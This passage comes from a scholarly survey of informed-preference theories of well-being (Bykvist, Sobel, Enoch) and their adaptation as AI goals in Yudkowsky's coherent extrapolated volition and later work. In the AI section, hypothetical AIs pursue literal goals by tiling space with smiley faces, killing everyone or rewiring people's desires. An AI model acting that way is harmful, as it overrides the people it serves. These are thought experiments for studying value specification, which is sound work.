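Shemmer's reading requires only that the information be public in principle, so it is less restrictive than Brandt's limit to the science of the day. It includes the link between smoking and lung cancer even for a smoker in 1850. But the informed self can no longer rely on what it learned only by living other lives. That restriction explains how the reading could escape Sobel's objection and why it fails in the case of the Bond film.

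Shemmer seems too strict about the ice cream. If a man has tried forty foods on a friend's recommendation and was glad each time, he has a reason to try the forty-first she recommends, even if she can't explain her choice or prove that her sensations match his. Shemmer could still say that the man's welfare cannot consist in a preference he has yet to form. But Sobel found this requirement too strict in the case of butter pecan, and someone who agrees with him will not feel forced to accept Shemmer's conclusion.

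### When the choice changes the person

An adviser who works from a person's present goals has a further difficulty if the choice will replace those goals. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses two such choices. A philosopher can take a teaching job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will prefer whichever life he leads. A woman knows that if she marries, she will adopt exacting ideals of marriage and wish she were single, but if she stays single, she will be less exacting and wish she were married.

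Bykvist represents such cases with a grid of numbers. A positive number means that the person favours a life, a negative number means that she disfavours it, and zero means that she is neutral. Each row shows her attitudes if she leads the life named on the left. With the lives filled in, his numbers for the career case are:

| Life he leads | Attitude to Oxford | Attitude to fiddling |
|---|---:|---:|
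| Philosopher in Oxford | **0** | −2 |
| Fiddler in Sweden | 6 | **8** |

For the marriage case they are:

| Life she leads | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
|---|---:|---:|
| Married | **−2** | 0 |
| Single | 8 | **6** |

Comparing the numbers within a row shows which life the person would prefer, but in each table the two rows show opposite preferences. Bykvist proposes comparing the numbers on the diagonal, shown here in bold, which represent the person's attitude to each life while leading it. The philosopher would be neutral about his life in Oxford and would favour his life in Sweden, so fiddling is better for him. The woman would dislike being married and would like being single, so staying single is better for her, even though she would prefer to be married if she were single.

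#### Why more information may not help

A defender of informed preferences might hope that the disagreement would disappear if both possible versions of the woman were fully informed. The single woman could learn that she would dislike being married. If she wants to marry only if she would still want to be married afterwards, learning this will change her mind. Bykvist guesses that many people now want marriage only on this condition.

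But she might want to marry because she believes that marriage is sacred, whether or not the people in it are glad to be married. She could then know exactly how she would feel and still want to marry just as much. Bykvist makes the same point about honesty. He now wants to be honest in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares. The two versions of the woman could know all the same facts, including facts about each other, and still disagree because they have different ideals.

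The theorist could guarantee agreement by stipulating that ideal desires always follow what is objectively worth wanting. But the desires would then be unnecessary, since the theorist could consult objective worth directly. Relying on the person's actual preferences also fails, because whichever place the philosopher went to, Oxford or Sweden, would be better for him. He would have to know what he was going to choose before the theory could help him choose.

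#### What the diagonal leaves out

Bykvist's standard also conflicts with a principle that sounds hard to deny: if someone would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, the preferred life is better for her. Suppose that while leading life A, she would rate A at zero (neutral) and life B at minus two. While leading B, she would rate A at eight and B at six. She would prefer A either way, so the principle implies that A is better for her. But Bykvist's standard compares her rating of A while leading A, which is zero, with her rating of B while leading B, which is six, so it implies that B is better. He gives up the principle, and with it the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for her.

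This is also a problem for the incomparability reply, which treats agreement among informed selves as enough to make one life better than another. If the person's informed selves had these attitudes, they would agree that A was better, even though each would be judging partly by a life she was not leading.

Bykvist needs to compare attitudes across possible versions of a person. In the career and marriage cases this is easy, because favouring a life is plainly a better attitude than being neutral or disliking it. But suppose the philosopher would favour life at Oxford to degree seven and life as a fiddler to degree eight. The theorist would then need a common scale for the two men he might become, which is the problem Rosati took from Gibbard. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. This shows that the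 comparisons make sense, but not how to tell when one attitude is slightly stronger than another.

Bykvist's model also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. He acknowledges that it does not address conflicts between a person's preferences at different times, so it does not help with Susan, whose informed selves at five, twenty and fifty may disagree about her life.

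The standard can also favour a life because the person living it expects little. In the marriage case, it ranks being married lower because the woman would judge her marriage more strictly. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he counts are already rational, autonomous and authentic, so he can exclude someone who is content only because of a drug. But Hanna in her village is neither drugged nor irrational. If she would rate her life there at eight and her life as an interpreter at six, the village life is better for her by his standard, even though she would never have heard of a city there.

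## Why improve desires at all? Sobel and Enoch, 1998 to 2016

Bykvist counts only rational and authentic attitudes, and most people in this debate likewise assume that a theorist may improve a person's desires somehow. The objections so far have mainly been that nobody can carry out the improvement. Even if somebody could, a theorist would still have to say which of an informed person's desires concern her own good. The theorist would also have to explain why improved desires count instead of her actual ones, if wanting a thing is what makes it good for her. Sobel wrote about sorting the desires in 1998. The philosopher David Enoch challenged the justification for improving them in 2005, and Sobel answered him in 2009.

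### The botanist and the rain forest

In his 1998 paper, Sobel sets aside the difficulties he raised in 1994 and grants the theorist an informed self. He then asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or give your career an important boost. Suppose Marta, a botanist, would save the forest. She knows exactly what the promotion would bring her and how she will feel without it, and she expects her own life to go somewhat worse. She seems to be making a sacrifice without being confused about anything.

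Sobel calls an account of welfare inclusive if it counts all of a person's informed preferences towards her welfare, and thinks that decision theorists usually assume such an account. On an inclusive account, Marta's preference for the forest means that saving it is better for her, so she sacrifices nothing. Overvold had already noticed that such theories make self-sacrifice impossible. Sobel is concerned that this creates a problem for consequentialists. Consequentialism often requires people to give up some of their own good for others, and on an inclusive account nobody could be moved to do that knowingly.

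He illustrates the problem with an example of Gibbard's. Iago and Desdemona have to divide a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if whatever she left would go to waste, but she prefers an even split because it is fair. An obvious compromise is to give each of them the average of what they would get if Iago decided and if Desdemona decided. Iago then gets three quarters of the cake and Desdemona gets one quarter, which penalizes her for being fair.

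The problem gets worse if Desdemona accepts the theory, because she will then regard a quarter as her proper share and prefer that division. An inclusive account treats this new preference as a fact about her interests, so the next compromise gives her an eighth, and after ten rounds she has 1/2,048 of the cake. The economist Kenneth Arrow, replying to Gibbard, agreed that penalizing altruists "hardly seems reasonable", but said he found it hard to state a coherent position.

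Sobel points out that the same thing can happen within one life. Suppose Susan at thirty wants whatever is best for her life as a whole, while Susan at sixty cares only about her life at sixty. A compromise between them favours the sixty-year-old for the same reason it favoured Iago. So a theorist who hopes to reconcile a person's informed selves at different ages by compromise has to know which of their preferences already take the other ages into account.

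### Leaving some desires out

Leaving out moral preferences would not fully solve the problem. It would exclude Desdemona's wish for fairness from her welfare and keep her appetite for cake, but people also care about their country, their department or their team, often more than they benefit from its success, and these concerns are not always moral. Sobel imagines developing a wish to maximize the welfare of everyone named David. This would hardly be a moral preference, and satisfying it need not do him any good.

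Overvold's test, that the wanted thing must require the person's own existence, has the opposite problem. A man can't keep his promise unless he exists, so his desire to keep it passes the test. But keeping it may ruin him, and most people would say that keeping it was bad for him.

Even a successful restriction would have a moral drawback. Marta's welfare would include her career but not the forest, so a consequentialist who promotes people's welfare would give her wish for the forest no weight, however deeply she held it. Sobel finds this an odd way of acting for her sake. He compares it to a waiter who hears a customer order salad, asks what she would want if health didn't matter, and brings her ice cream because she said she wanted it. On this theory, even a person alone on a desert island would be morally obliged to pursue her own welfare instead of what mattered more to her, although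 her choice affected nobody else.

He therefore proposes that morality should promote whatever the informed person wants it to promote on her behalf, given that she knows how her preferences will be combined with other people's. He calls this the autonomy principle. When friends are choosing a film, "I'd like to see this one" can mean that the group ought to see it, all things considered, or it can be one vote from a speaker who wants the group to see whichever film wins. Desdemona thought she was being asked how the cake should be divided, and she answered honestly. Had she known that the procedure would take care of fairness, she could have claimed the whole cake, as Iago did, and splitting the difference between their claims would have given them half each.

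The economist Amartya Sen raises an objection that Sobel finds powerful. Even if an idealist is ready to give up all his well-being for a cause, other people are not entitled to ignore his hunger just because doing so wouldn't harm the cause. Sobel suggests that others might always be morally required to take a person's basic needs into account, and that the autonomy principle might settle the rest. This amendment seems sensible, but it makes the principle less appealing, because the idealist's needs now count whether or not he wants them to.

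The autonomy principle is also not a theory of welfare, as Sobel himself says. A climber may want to reach a summit without anyone's help. She would not want others to promote this goal on moral grounds, but reaching the summit could still make her life go better. So the paper does not give informed preference theorists a way to pick out the desires that matter to welfare. This gap remained when Sobel reprinted the paper in 2016. King (2019), in *David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, notes that a full subjectivist treatment of well-being would need to fill it.

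### Charging the battery

Whichever desires the theorist keeps, she will usually want to improve them, and two of Sobel's cases from 2009 show why. In the first, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. In the second, Sobel has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but he would love it if he did, so eating some might still be good for him. Replacing actual desires with informed ones seems to fix both problems, by removing the desire for the marriage and adding a desire for pineapple.

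In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch accepted for the sake of argument that informed desires always give the right verdicts, but asked what reason a desire theorist could have for preferring them. We charge the battery in a watch because there is a fact about what time it is, and a charged watch is more likely to show it. Suppose instead that the time were whatever the watch showed. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Enoch says that then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". We would have no reason to charge the battery for the sake of accuracy.

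The watch example presents a dilemma for subjectivists, who hold that desires make things good for people, which is the constitutive use of the informed self. If they rely on actual desires, they have a natural reason for doing so, but they have to say that the woman should marry her sweetheart. If they rely on informed desires, they get the better verdict, but their reason for informing them seems to be that informed desires are more reliable. Desires can only be reliable about something, so subjectivists would then be using them as evidence of a good that does not depend on them, which would mean giving up subjectivism.

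A defender of informed preference theories might say that better verdicts are reason enough to improve desires. Enoch replied that many different theories could be built to give the right verdicts, so a theory needs some other support too. The defender might also point to ordinary practice, as David Lewis did, since people who wonder whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thought they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover.

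Enoch allowed one large exception. His argument, he conceded, does not count against a theorist who says that ordinary thinking about value is partly confused and offers her account as a replacement that keeps what is worth keeping. Sobel observes that several of the best-known theories, including Brandt's and Railton's, were proposals of this kind, so Enoch's official conclusion is narrower than the watch example suggests.

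### Sobel's answer

Sobel doubts that anyone adopted full information to get answers they had already decided on. Critics constantly complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want. A theorist who wanted particular answers would be unlikely to choose an idealization whose results are so hard to predict.

His main answer is that information improves a person's view of the options and does not have to improve her judgment of their value. He describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. To make sure she responds only to the taste of the ice cream, the testers clean her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They don't need an opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer, and they could run the test without knowing which flavour was which.

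Enoch could reply that this case is like the watch, because the woman liked pistachio best before anyone tested her and a clean palate helps the test reveal that. This seems true, but the test reveals a fact about what she likes, which is independent of the test but not of her. A subjectivist can therefore accept it without admitting that some flavours are better for people whatever they like. Enoch's dilemma works only if anything worth tracking must be independent of the person's attitudes as well as of the procedure for finding it out.

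#### The sweetheart and the pineapple again

The sweetheart case suits this answer well. The woman's desire rests on a picture of a marriage she can't have with this man, and a theorist can discount it without any view about which marriages are worth wanting. Sobel admits that in an ordinary sense she does want to marry him. But he claims that her desire is not responsive to the marriage as it would be, and that desires that are responsive to their objects form a natural group. He remarks that if subjectivists had favoured unresponsive desires instead, their choice really would look ad hoc.

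The pineapple case is harder, because Sobel has no desire for pineapple that a theorist could correct. Sobel could say that his indifference is as badly informed as the woman's longing, since he has never tasted pineapple. But if the theorist discounts his indifference too, he is left with no attitude towards pineapple at all, and the theory does not yet imply that eating it would be good for him. To get that result, she has to count a desire that he doesn't have but would have if he were informed.

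For this step he relies on his argument about butter pecan ice cream, that the taste would suit the palate he already has. Accuracy therefore explains why some desires should be dropped, but whether new ones should be added depends on how well they fit the person.

#### The presumption in favour of actual desires

Enoch can ask why a desire should gain authority by being accurate about its object. Sobel offers no deeper principle from which this follows, so he may seem only to have described what people already found attractive about informed desires. But he may not need such a principle, because Enoch had allowed that if the ideas behind desire theories did not favour actual desires from the start, the better verdicts of informed desires would be reason enough to appeal to them. It would therefore be enough for Sobel to show that these ideas are neutral between actual and informed desires.

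Enoch thought they were not neutral. Railton had said that a person's good must be able to engage her, and Enoch took this to be about the person as she actually is. Sobel replied that actual desires are a poor guide to what engages someone. Enoch would have the subjectivist count every actual desire, including those the person rejects. But a smoker who hates her craving is more alienated from it than from the pineapple she has not yet tasted. If the aim is to connect a person with her good in a way she can recognize, we should not presume that everything she happens to want counts.

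Sobel also considers a way to avoid the dispute, which he attributes to the philosopher Donald Hubin. On Hubin's view, the only desires that count are those a person actually has for things for their own sake, and information just shows her how to satisfy them. Someone ordering ice cream already wants a flavour she will enjoy, and tasting the flavours tells her which one that is. Murphy and Noggle treat the case of lonely Dave and his cat in a similar way. But Enoch demands a reason for this restriction as well, since it also counts some actual desires and ignores others. His challenge therefore threatens nearly every desire theory anyone has defended, and a theorist who does not share his objectivism may take that as a sign that his standard is too high.

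Enoch (2010) was not persuaded. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* returns to the point that philosophers who base facts about value on people's responses rarely count all the actual responses. This fairly describes Sobel, who thinks he has a reason for being selective. Sobel seems to have the better argument on the narrow question of whether a subjectivist can have such a reason and remain a subjectivist.

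#### What the answer costs

This answer makes the 1994 objection more pressing, though. Sobel's reason for idealizing is that it gives a person what Sidgwick called a perfect forecast of her options, and he says that an idealization loses this support to the extent that it can't provide the forecast. In a note, he recalls the example of a person's possible first kisses from his earlier argument. An informed self who had lived through many of them could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. Sobel writes that the lack of any intelligible way to forecast all the available options would damage the full information account.

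So the reply to Enoch is strongest for the ice cream, where a clean palate is easy to arrange. It is weaker for Hanna's choice between the village and the travels, because she seems unable to view both accurately. A theorist could answer Enoch completely and still not be able to say what Hanna's informed desires are.

### The objector as defender

In 2016 Sobel collected fifteen essays in *From Valuing to Value: A Defense of Subjectivism*, including the 1994 paper as chapter 2 and the reply to Enoch as chapter 13. The 1994 paper makes the best-known objection to full information accounts, but it does not refute subjectivism, which Sobel defends. Its argument concerns theories that require one informed self to compare a person's possible lives. A subjectivist can instead hold an actual-desire theory or measure satisfaction within each life separately. In 2009 Sobel still called informed desire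 accounts "the most plausible account on the table".

Asarnow, in *Review of David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, quotes Sobel as "not at all confident" that subjective accounts are correct. Sobel prefers to weigh the view's advantages against its disadvantages, and King finds the way he does this frustrating. Late in the book, Sobel argues that full information is well motivated, but early on he is pessimistic about anyone's chances of describing it. King asks how much this pessimism should count against subjectivism overall, a question Sobel leaves unanswered in the book.

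King also notices that Sobel seems to rely on the kind of argument that Enoch criticized. In one chapter, Sobel rejects Bernard Williams's way of idealizing because it gives the wrong verdicts in cases that Railton's gets right. Elson, in *David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, describes a case of this type, a traveller checking a departures board, which is similar to the case of the filmgoer and her listings. King doesn't think this tension is serious. Sobel could say that a theorist who has an independent reason for idealizing may use verdicts to choose how to idealize.

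#### Asking only for accuracy

Requiring less information is one way to reduce the conflict between the two chapters. Elson points out that correcting a person's false beliefs is quite different from giving her all the true ones. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart needs to learn that they are incompatible, but she doesn't need to know what it would be like to be a deep-sea diver. Elson makes this point on behalf of Williams, and thinks a less idealized version of Williams's view escapes some of Sobel's criticisms.

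Sobel (2017) takes a broadly similar view in *How to be a Subjectivist*. He favours an idealization that gives authority to attitudes that respond to their object as it is, not as the person falsely imagines it. He mentions the worry about "stuffing a single head" with different lives, which isolatable theories avoid by scoring each life on its own. Defenders of these theories disagree with full information theorists about whether the attitudes that matter compare whole lives, but he thinks both sides agree that these attitudes must be accurately informed about their objects.

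That leaves the question of what makes an idealization legitimate. Sobel requires it to be procedural, meaning that it must not assume some goods are worthier of desire than others. But a theory that counted only the desires a person has on Tuesdays would pass this test, so he adds that the procedure must help to reveal what the person really cares about. This rules out the Tuesday theory, but it leaves unclear how to tell what someone really cares about. A man may care about courage when he is calm and about safety when he is frightened, with accurate information both times, so accuracy alone does not show which is his real concern. Sobel allows that people can be wrong about which method reveals their true concerns, so the theorist can't simply ask him.

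#### From ice cream to everything else

Sobel's positive case for subjectivism starts from matters of taste. If one person prefers chocolate ice cream and another vanilla, and both know what the flavours are like, it is hard to see what makes chocolate better for the first person except that she likes it more. Sobel generalises this as the Minimal Resonance Constraint, which says that in matters of mere taste, an option benefits someone only if she would favour it in some way, at least if she were rational and aware. The constraint is a narrower version of Railton's claim about a person's good as a whole, and Sobel thinks it is much harder to deny.

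An objectivist can answer that chocolate is better for her because it gives her more pleasure, and that pleasure is good whatever anyone thinks of it. Sobel replies that a pleasure is just a feeling that a person wants in the right sort of way, so her attitudes still explain why chocolate is better for her. Bramble disagrees. He thinks pleasure may be one particular kind of feeling, and that we fail to describe it only because we are poor at introspection.

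Even if Sobel is right about pleasure, he still has to extend his view from cases like ice cream to the rest of life. These include Rawls's man who counts blades of grass, and Gibbard's anorexic woman, who has perfectly coherent preferences and can't bear to be plump enough to survive. Many people think they know what would be good for the person in such cases, whatever that person's informed attitudes are. Sobel regards morality as harder still, because his view implies that someone could have no reason to be decent. He can't promise that better information would change such a person's mind, because in 1999 he argued against the idea that the desires of rational people converge. Asarnow counts fifteen arguments in the book meant to weaken the intuition that everyone has a reason to be decent, and is persuaded more by those about the rarity of exceptions than by those that explain the intuition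 as a mistake.

The book improves on Sidgwick's formula in one respect. Sidgwick's young man could foresee his old age perfectly and still not care about it. According to Bramble, Sobel argues that a person's reasons should depend on the informed concerns she has at every time in her life, so the old man's dislike of pain gives the young man a reason to prevent it. But this could also give weight to desires she has abandoned, such as a childhood wish to drive a fire truck. Sobel suggests counting a desire only if it concerns the time at which she has it. This restriction excludes the fire truck wish, but it would also exclude a young woman's long-held wish that her old age be useful, unless she still has it when she is old.

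Asarnow's main objection is that the argument from taste doesn't count against a mixed view, on which some reasons depend on what a person likes and others don't. A defender of such a view can agree with Sobel about ice cream and still hold that everyone has a reason to be decent. Sobel complains that mixed views are less unified and that their defenders must explain how the two kinds of value trade off. Asarnow doubts that this will persuade many of them.

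Sobel has since worked on a mixed view himself. He and the philosopher Steven Wall published *A Robust Hybrid Theory of Well-Being* in 2021 (Sobel 2024). Hybrid theories hold that welfare depends on both a person's attitudes and goods that are independent of those attitudes. A hybrid theorist can use informed desires to find out which flavour is better for someone without relying on them to settle whether the anorexic woman would be better off alive.

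## Extrapolated preferences as a goal for AI, 2004 to 2013

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed people's improved desires as the goal for an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), worried about an AI that could redesign itself and become extremely powerful. If its makers had trained it to make humans smile, it might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He did not trust a list of moral principles either, because the programmers would leave things out. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong. So he looked for a way to have the AI work out its goal from people themselves.

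In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his volition. He gives several reasons why handing over A would not help Fred: Fred would be happier with B, he would later wish he had chosen it, he wanted whichever box held the diamond, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Only the last reason relies on an informed preference theory. The reasons all support giving Fred B, but they can conflict in other cases. A man addicted to Parfit's drug may be glad of his dose every morning, although he would have refused the first injection if he had known what it would do.

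### Replacing the beliefs and running the model again

Yudkowsky later described the basic operation using a person who is about to drink bleach. The AI watches her and builds a model of how she makes decisions. Call the model D, her values V and her beliefs B. The operation then has two runs:

> D(V, B of the woman) = drink from the glass
>
> D(V, B of the AI) = leave the glass and look for water

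The first run predicts what she will do. In the second run, the AI keeps her values in the model but replaces her beliefs with its own, including the fact that the glass contains bleach. The result is what she would choose if she knew what the AI knows.

Yudkowsky explained the appeal of this by comparing it with chess. Telling a chess program to make good moves is useless, and so is telling it to make wise and well-informed ones. But a programmer can define a good move as one that leads to a win against any reply. A computer with unlimited time could find such moves by searching, and programmers can look for approximations that need less computation. He thought informed preferences offered something similar for human values, since adding knowledge to a model and running it for longer at least sound like things a computer could do.

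The operation works only if V stays fixed while B changes. The bleach case is easy because the woman's thirst stays the same when her beliefs are corrected. Hanna's case is hard because her delight in the harvest supper depends on her never having heard of a city. Before the AI can replace her beliefs, someone has to decide whether that delight is one of her values or a product of her ignorance, which is the question Hanna+ was supposed to settle. Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and thought most of the difficulty would be in extracting coherent values from it.

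### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this operation to everyone alive and improves more than just their beliefs. Yudkowsky stated it in one long sentence, which he called poetic, and explained each clause.

The first four clauses describe how the AI should change its model of a person. First, the modeled person should know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. Second, she should think faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method after another week of thought. Third, she should be more the person she wishes she were. For example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified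 by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. Fourth, the AI should model people as having "grown up farther together", rather than each alone in a padded cell, because people change by talking to one another.

The next two clauses concern when to act on the result. Where the extrapolation diverges because humanity has not yet decided, the AI should leave the options open. Where people's wishes conflict, it should act on those that cohere. Coherence is not a majority vote, since a strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 percent. The last two clauses apply the process to itself. The AI should consider only the desires that Fred would want it to consider, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

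The clause about the people we wish we were offers a solution to Noggle's problem of which traits to give the informed self. The theorist no longer has to choose whether to make a man more spiritual or more worldly, because the choice follows from the man's own wishes about himself. Yudkowsky put knowledge and speed of thought before wisdom. Asking what a person would count as wisdom if she were wiser already assumes an account of wisdom, but one can ask what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. This avoids building the designer's ideals into the informed self. It helps less with someone like Randy, who admires both selfishness and friendship, and Yudkowsky conceded that uncertainty about what kind of person to be could affect millions of later decisions.

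Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the person contradicts herself, as when she would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her. She would readily agree with a short-distance result, need long education to accept a medium-distance one, and be baffled by a long-distance one. If our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow, he thought this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

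The idea of distance is close to Rosati's worry about why Vera should care what Vera+ wants, and giving distant wishes less power to compel than to forbid is a sensible response. But in a passage he added to the same essay, Yudkowsky demoted his rules about how much influence such wishes should have. He now thought the rules belonged to a world that people might choose to live in, and could appear in the AI's first instructions only if they did not make those instructions too hard to replace. He meant CEV to be used once, to find out what people would want a superintelligent machine to do, or whether they would want one at all. Arbital's later account calls CEV unsuitable for anybody's first advanced AI, partly because terms like "know more" are themselves complicated and value-laden.

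### Muehlhauser and Helm's recommendation

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) arrived at the same family of theories by examining problems with the others. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, literally and with unlimited power, whatever moral principles you give it. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel intense pleasure. If you tell it to minimize suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. If you tell it to satisfy people's actual desires, which conflict with one another and are often inconsistent, it might find it easiest to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

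The rewiring example best shows why informed preferences looked promising. After the rewiring, everyone would have what they wanted, so a genie that counted satisfied desires would have no reason to stop. But almost anyone who understood the plan in advance would object to it, and an AI that followed people's informed preferences would have to give weight to that objection.

Muehlhauser and Helm also cite evidence that people know too little about their desires to write them down. In one experiment, men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. People also often want their desires to be different. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she didn't. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that an AI should follow the values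 people would reach by reflecting on their desires. The AI would then not be locked into the values people held when it was switched on.

Some of the other advantages they list are guesses. Extrapolation may remove contradictions from a person's preferences and make them simpler. But it could also add preferences, since Sobel would have one more desire after tasting pineapple, and someone who learned about a thousand possible lives might want something from most of them.

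They also hope that extrapolation will bring different people closer together. If Johnny wants to worship Jesus, Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. Correcting their beliefs would remove a source of disagreement, but it would not give them a common aim. Johnny might then devote himself to his family and Abir to the poor.

Muehlhauser and Helm list convergence as an open question, along with which method of extrapolation to use and why, whose values to extrapolate, and whether a computer could do it without causing unacceptable harm. They single out "grown up farther together" as an especially vulnerable clause. On convergence they cite Sobel's 1999 paper, *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*; they cite his 1994 paper only in a list of works on theories of this kind. In the 1999 paper, Sobel replies to the philosopher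 Michael Smith, who claimed in *The Moral Problem* that statements about what people have reason to do can be true only if fully rational people would come to desire the same things, and that we can have some confidence that they would. Sobel argues that Smith does not adequately justify either claim.

The two papers create different problems for an AI designer. The 1999 paper is about agreement between people who may each have definite informed preferences, while the 1994 paper is about whether even one person has them. CEV can tolerate a good deal of disagreement between people. On Arbital's account, if people would agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but would disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. If the extrapolation found no agreement even about paperclips, the designers should suspect their definition.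 There is no similar way to handle undefined individual preferences, because there would be nothing to compare.

### Gwern on the informed self who never errs

Muehlhauser asked Gwern to look into Sobel's 1994 argument, and Gwern noticed that the theory it attacks sounds very much like CEV. He mainly criticises the requirement that the informed self assess all of a person's lives without error. He first strengthens Sobel's case with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If we treat lives as programs, and some lives are good and others are not, no informed self could judge every life correctly.

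Gwern says that Sobel's argument would rule out every moral theory. A utilitarian might discover a bomb that will destroy a planet if a certain program ever halts, and have no way of finding out whether it will. Someone who believes in a duty to respect persons might not be able to tell whether the computer he is about to restart is conscious, as it claims to be. Gwern concludes that the argument proves too much and that we should allow the informed self to make mistakes, in which case most of Sobel's case fails.

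The theorem matters less than it seems to, because human lives end. Anyone with a fast enough computer could check a program that stops after eighty years by running it to the end. The bomb is a better example, but it also shows the limits of the reply. The program will either halt or not, whatever the utilitarian believes, so she can be wrong about it. In the constitutive use, there is no such independent fact behind Hanna+'s preferences, so Gwern's criticism helps someone who uses them as evidence but does little for Railton or Harsanyi.

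In 2013 Muehlhauser and a co-author defended CEV, focusing on Personal CEV, the extrapolated volition of one individual, because a CEV for humanity may need it as an input. In one version, the AI extrapolates each person's volition separately and then combines the results through negotiation. They pointed out that ideal advisor theorists are trying to define what is good for a person, so their theories must give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV only has to help an AI find out what is good for that person with reasonable accuracy, so that the AI can decide what kind of successor to build.

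#### What the extrapolation is evidence of

Yudkowsky's writings seem to support two different views of extrapolated preferences: that they are evidence of what is right, and that they determine what is right. In 2004 he wrote that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions if he disagreed with it, which fits the first view. But Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out a theory on which "right" means whatever would result from extrapolating the speaker's present way of making decisions. This theory concerns what is right, not what is good for one person, but it has the same structure as the ideal advisor theories of Harsanyi and Railton, which the page lists among its closest antecedents.

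Arbital compares the extrapolation to counting apples. People can miscount the apples on a table, and a pill that made them see seven would not change how many there are. Similarly, a pill that made someone want to murder children would not make murder right, because "right" refers to the extrapolation of the person she is now, before taking the pill. An AI could run a rough version of that extrapolation and tell her something true about what is right, just as it could count grains of sand for her.

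On this theory, the AI's rough extrapolation is evidence of what a perfect extrapolation would produce, and the perfect extrapolation is what makes the answer correct. The informed self therefore still has a constitutive role, one step further back. The comparison with apples also assumes that order doesn't affect the result, which is the point Sobel and Railton were worried about. Counting apples gives the same number whichever apple you start with, but nobody has shown that you get the same person whichever facts she learns first. If you don't, the rough extrapolation has no single result to approximate.

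A designer could instead treat informed wishes as evidence of something separate, as Campbell does with satisfaction, but she would then have to check how reliable that evidence is. Trying definitions of CEV until one gave acceptable answers would be a mistake. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the definition that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

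### A parliament of one person's selves

Muehlhauser and his co-author considered how the parliamentary model would handle Sobel's four objections. In this model, the AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from her at different ages and taking her along different paths. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote and make trades until they reach a verdict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a similar parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The two authors claimed that the model avoids three of the objections but may still face the fourth, about the informed self who thinks her ordinary self would be better off dead.

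The first objection the parliament is supposed to avoid concerns conflicting verdicts. If Susan's informed selves at twenty and fifty disagree, the parliament gives them a way to decide. Yudkowsky said more bluntly that there can't be too many voices, only more than the available hardware can model. But Sobel's difficulty was how to combine the voices, which more computing power does not help solve.

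Suppose the AI extrapolates three versions of the orphan monk. The first sampled other work and went back to the monastery, the second spent thirty years in a kitchen, and the third spent thirty years in a garden. Call the life of a monk A, that of a cook B and that of a gardener C. They rank the lives as follows:

- First version: A over B, and B over C
- Second version: B over C, and C over A
- Third version: C over A, and A over B

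Each version has consistent preferences and ranks the life it knows best first. But the first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Every life loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting has no winner. If the parliament votes on two lives at a time and drops the loser, the result depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order chooses the monk's career. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

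Such cycles need not be common. If three voters ranked three lives at random, the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18. But that chance rises with the number of lives, and a person has very many possible lives.

Trading is meant to help here, because a version that cares a lot about one decision can spend more of its influence on it. This requires the parliament to measure how much each version cares. Suppose each one scores the lives from zero to ten:

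| Version | Monk (A) | Cook (B) | Gardener (C) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | **16** | 14 |

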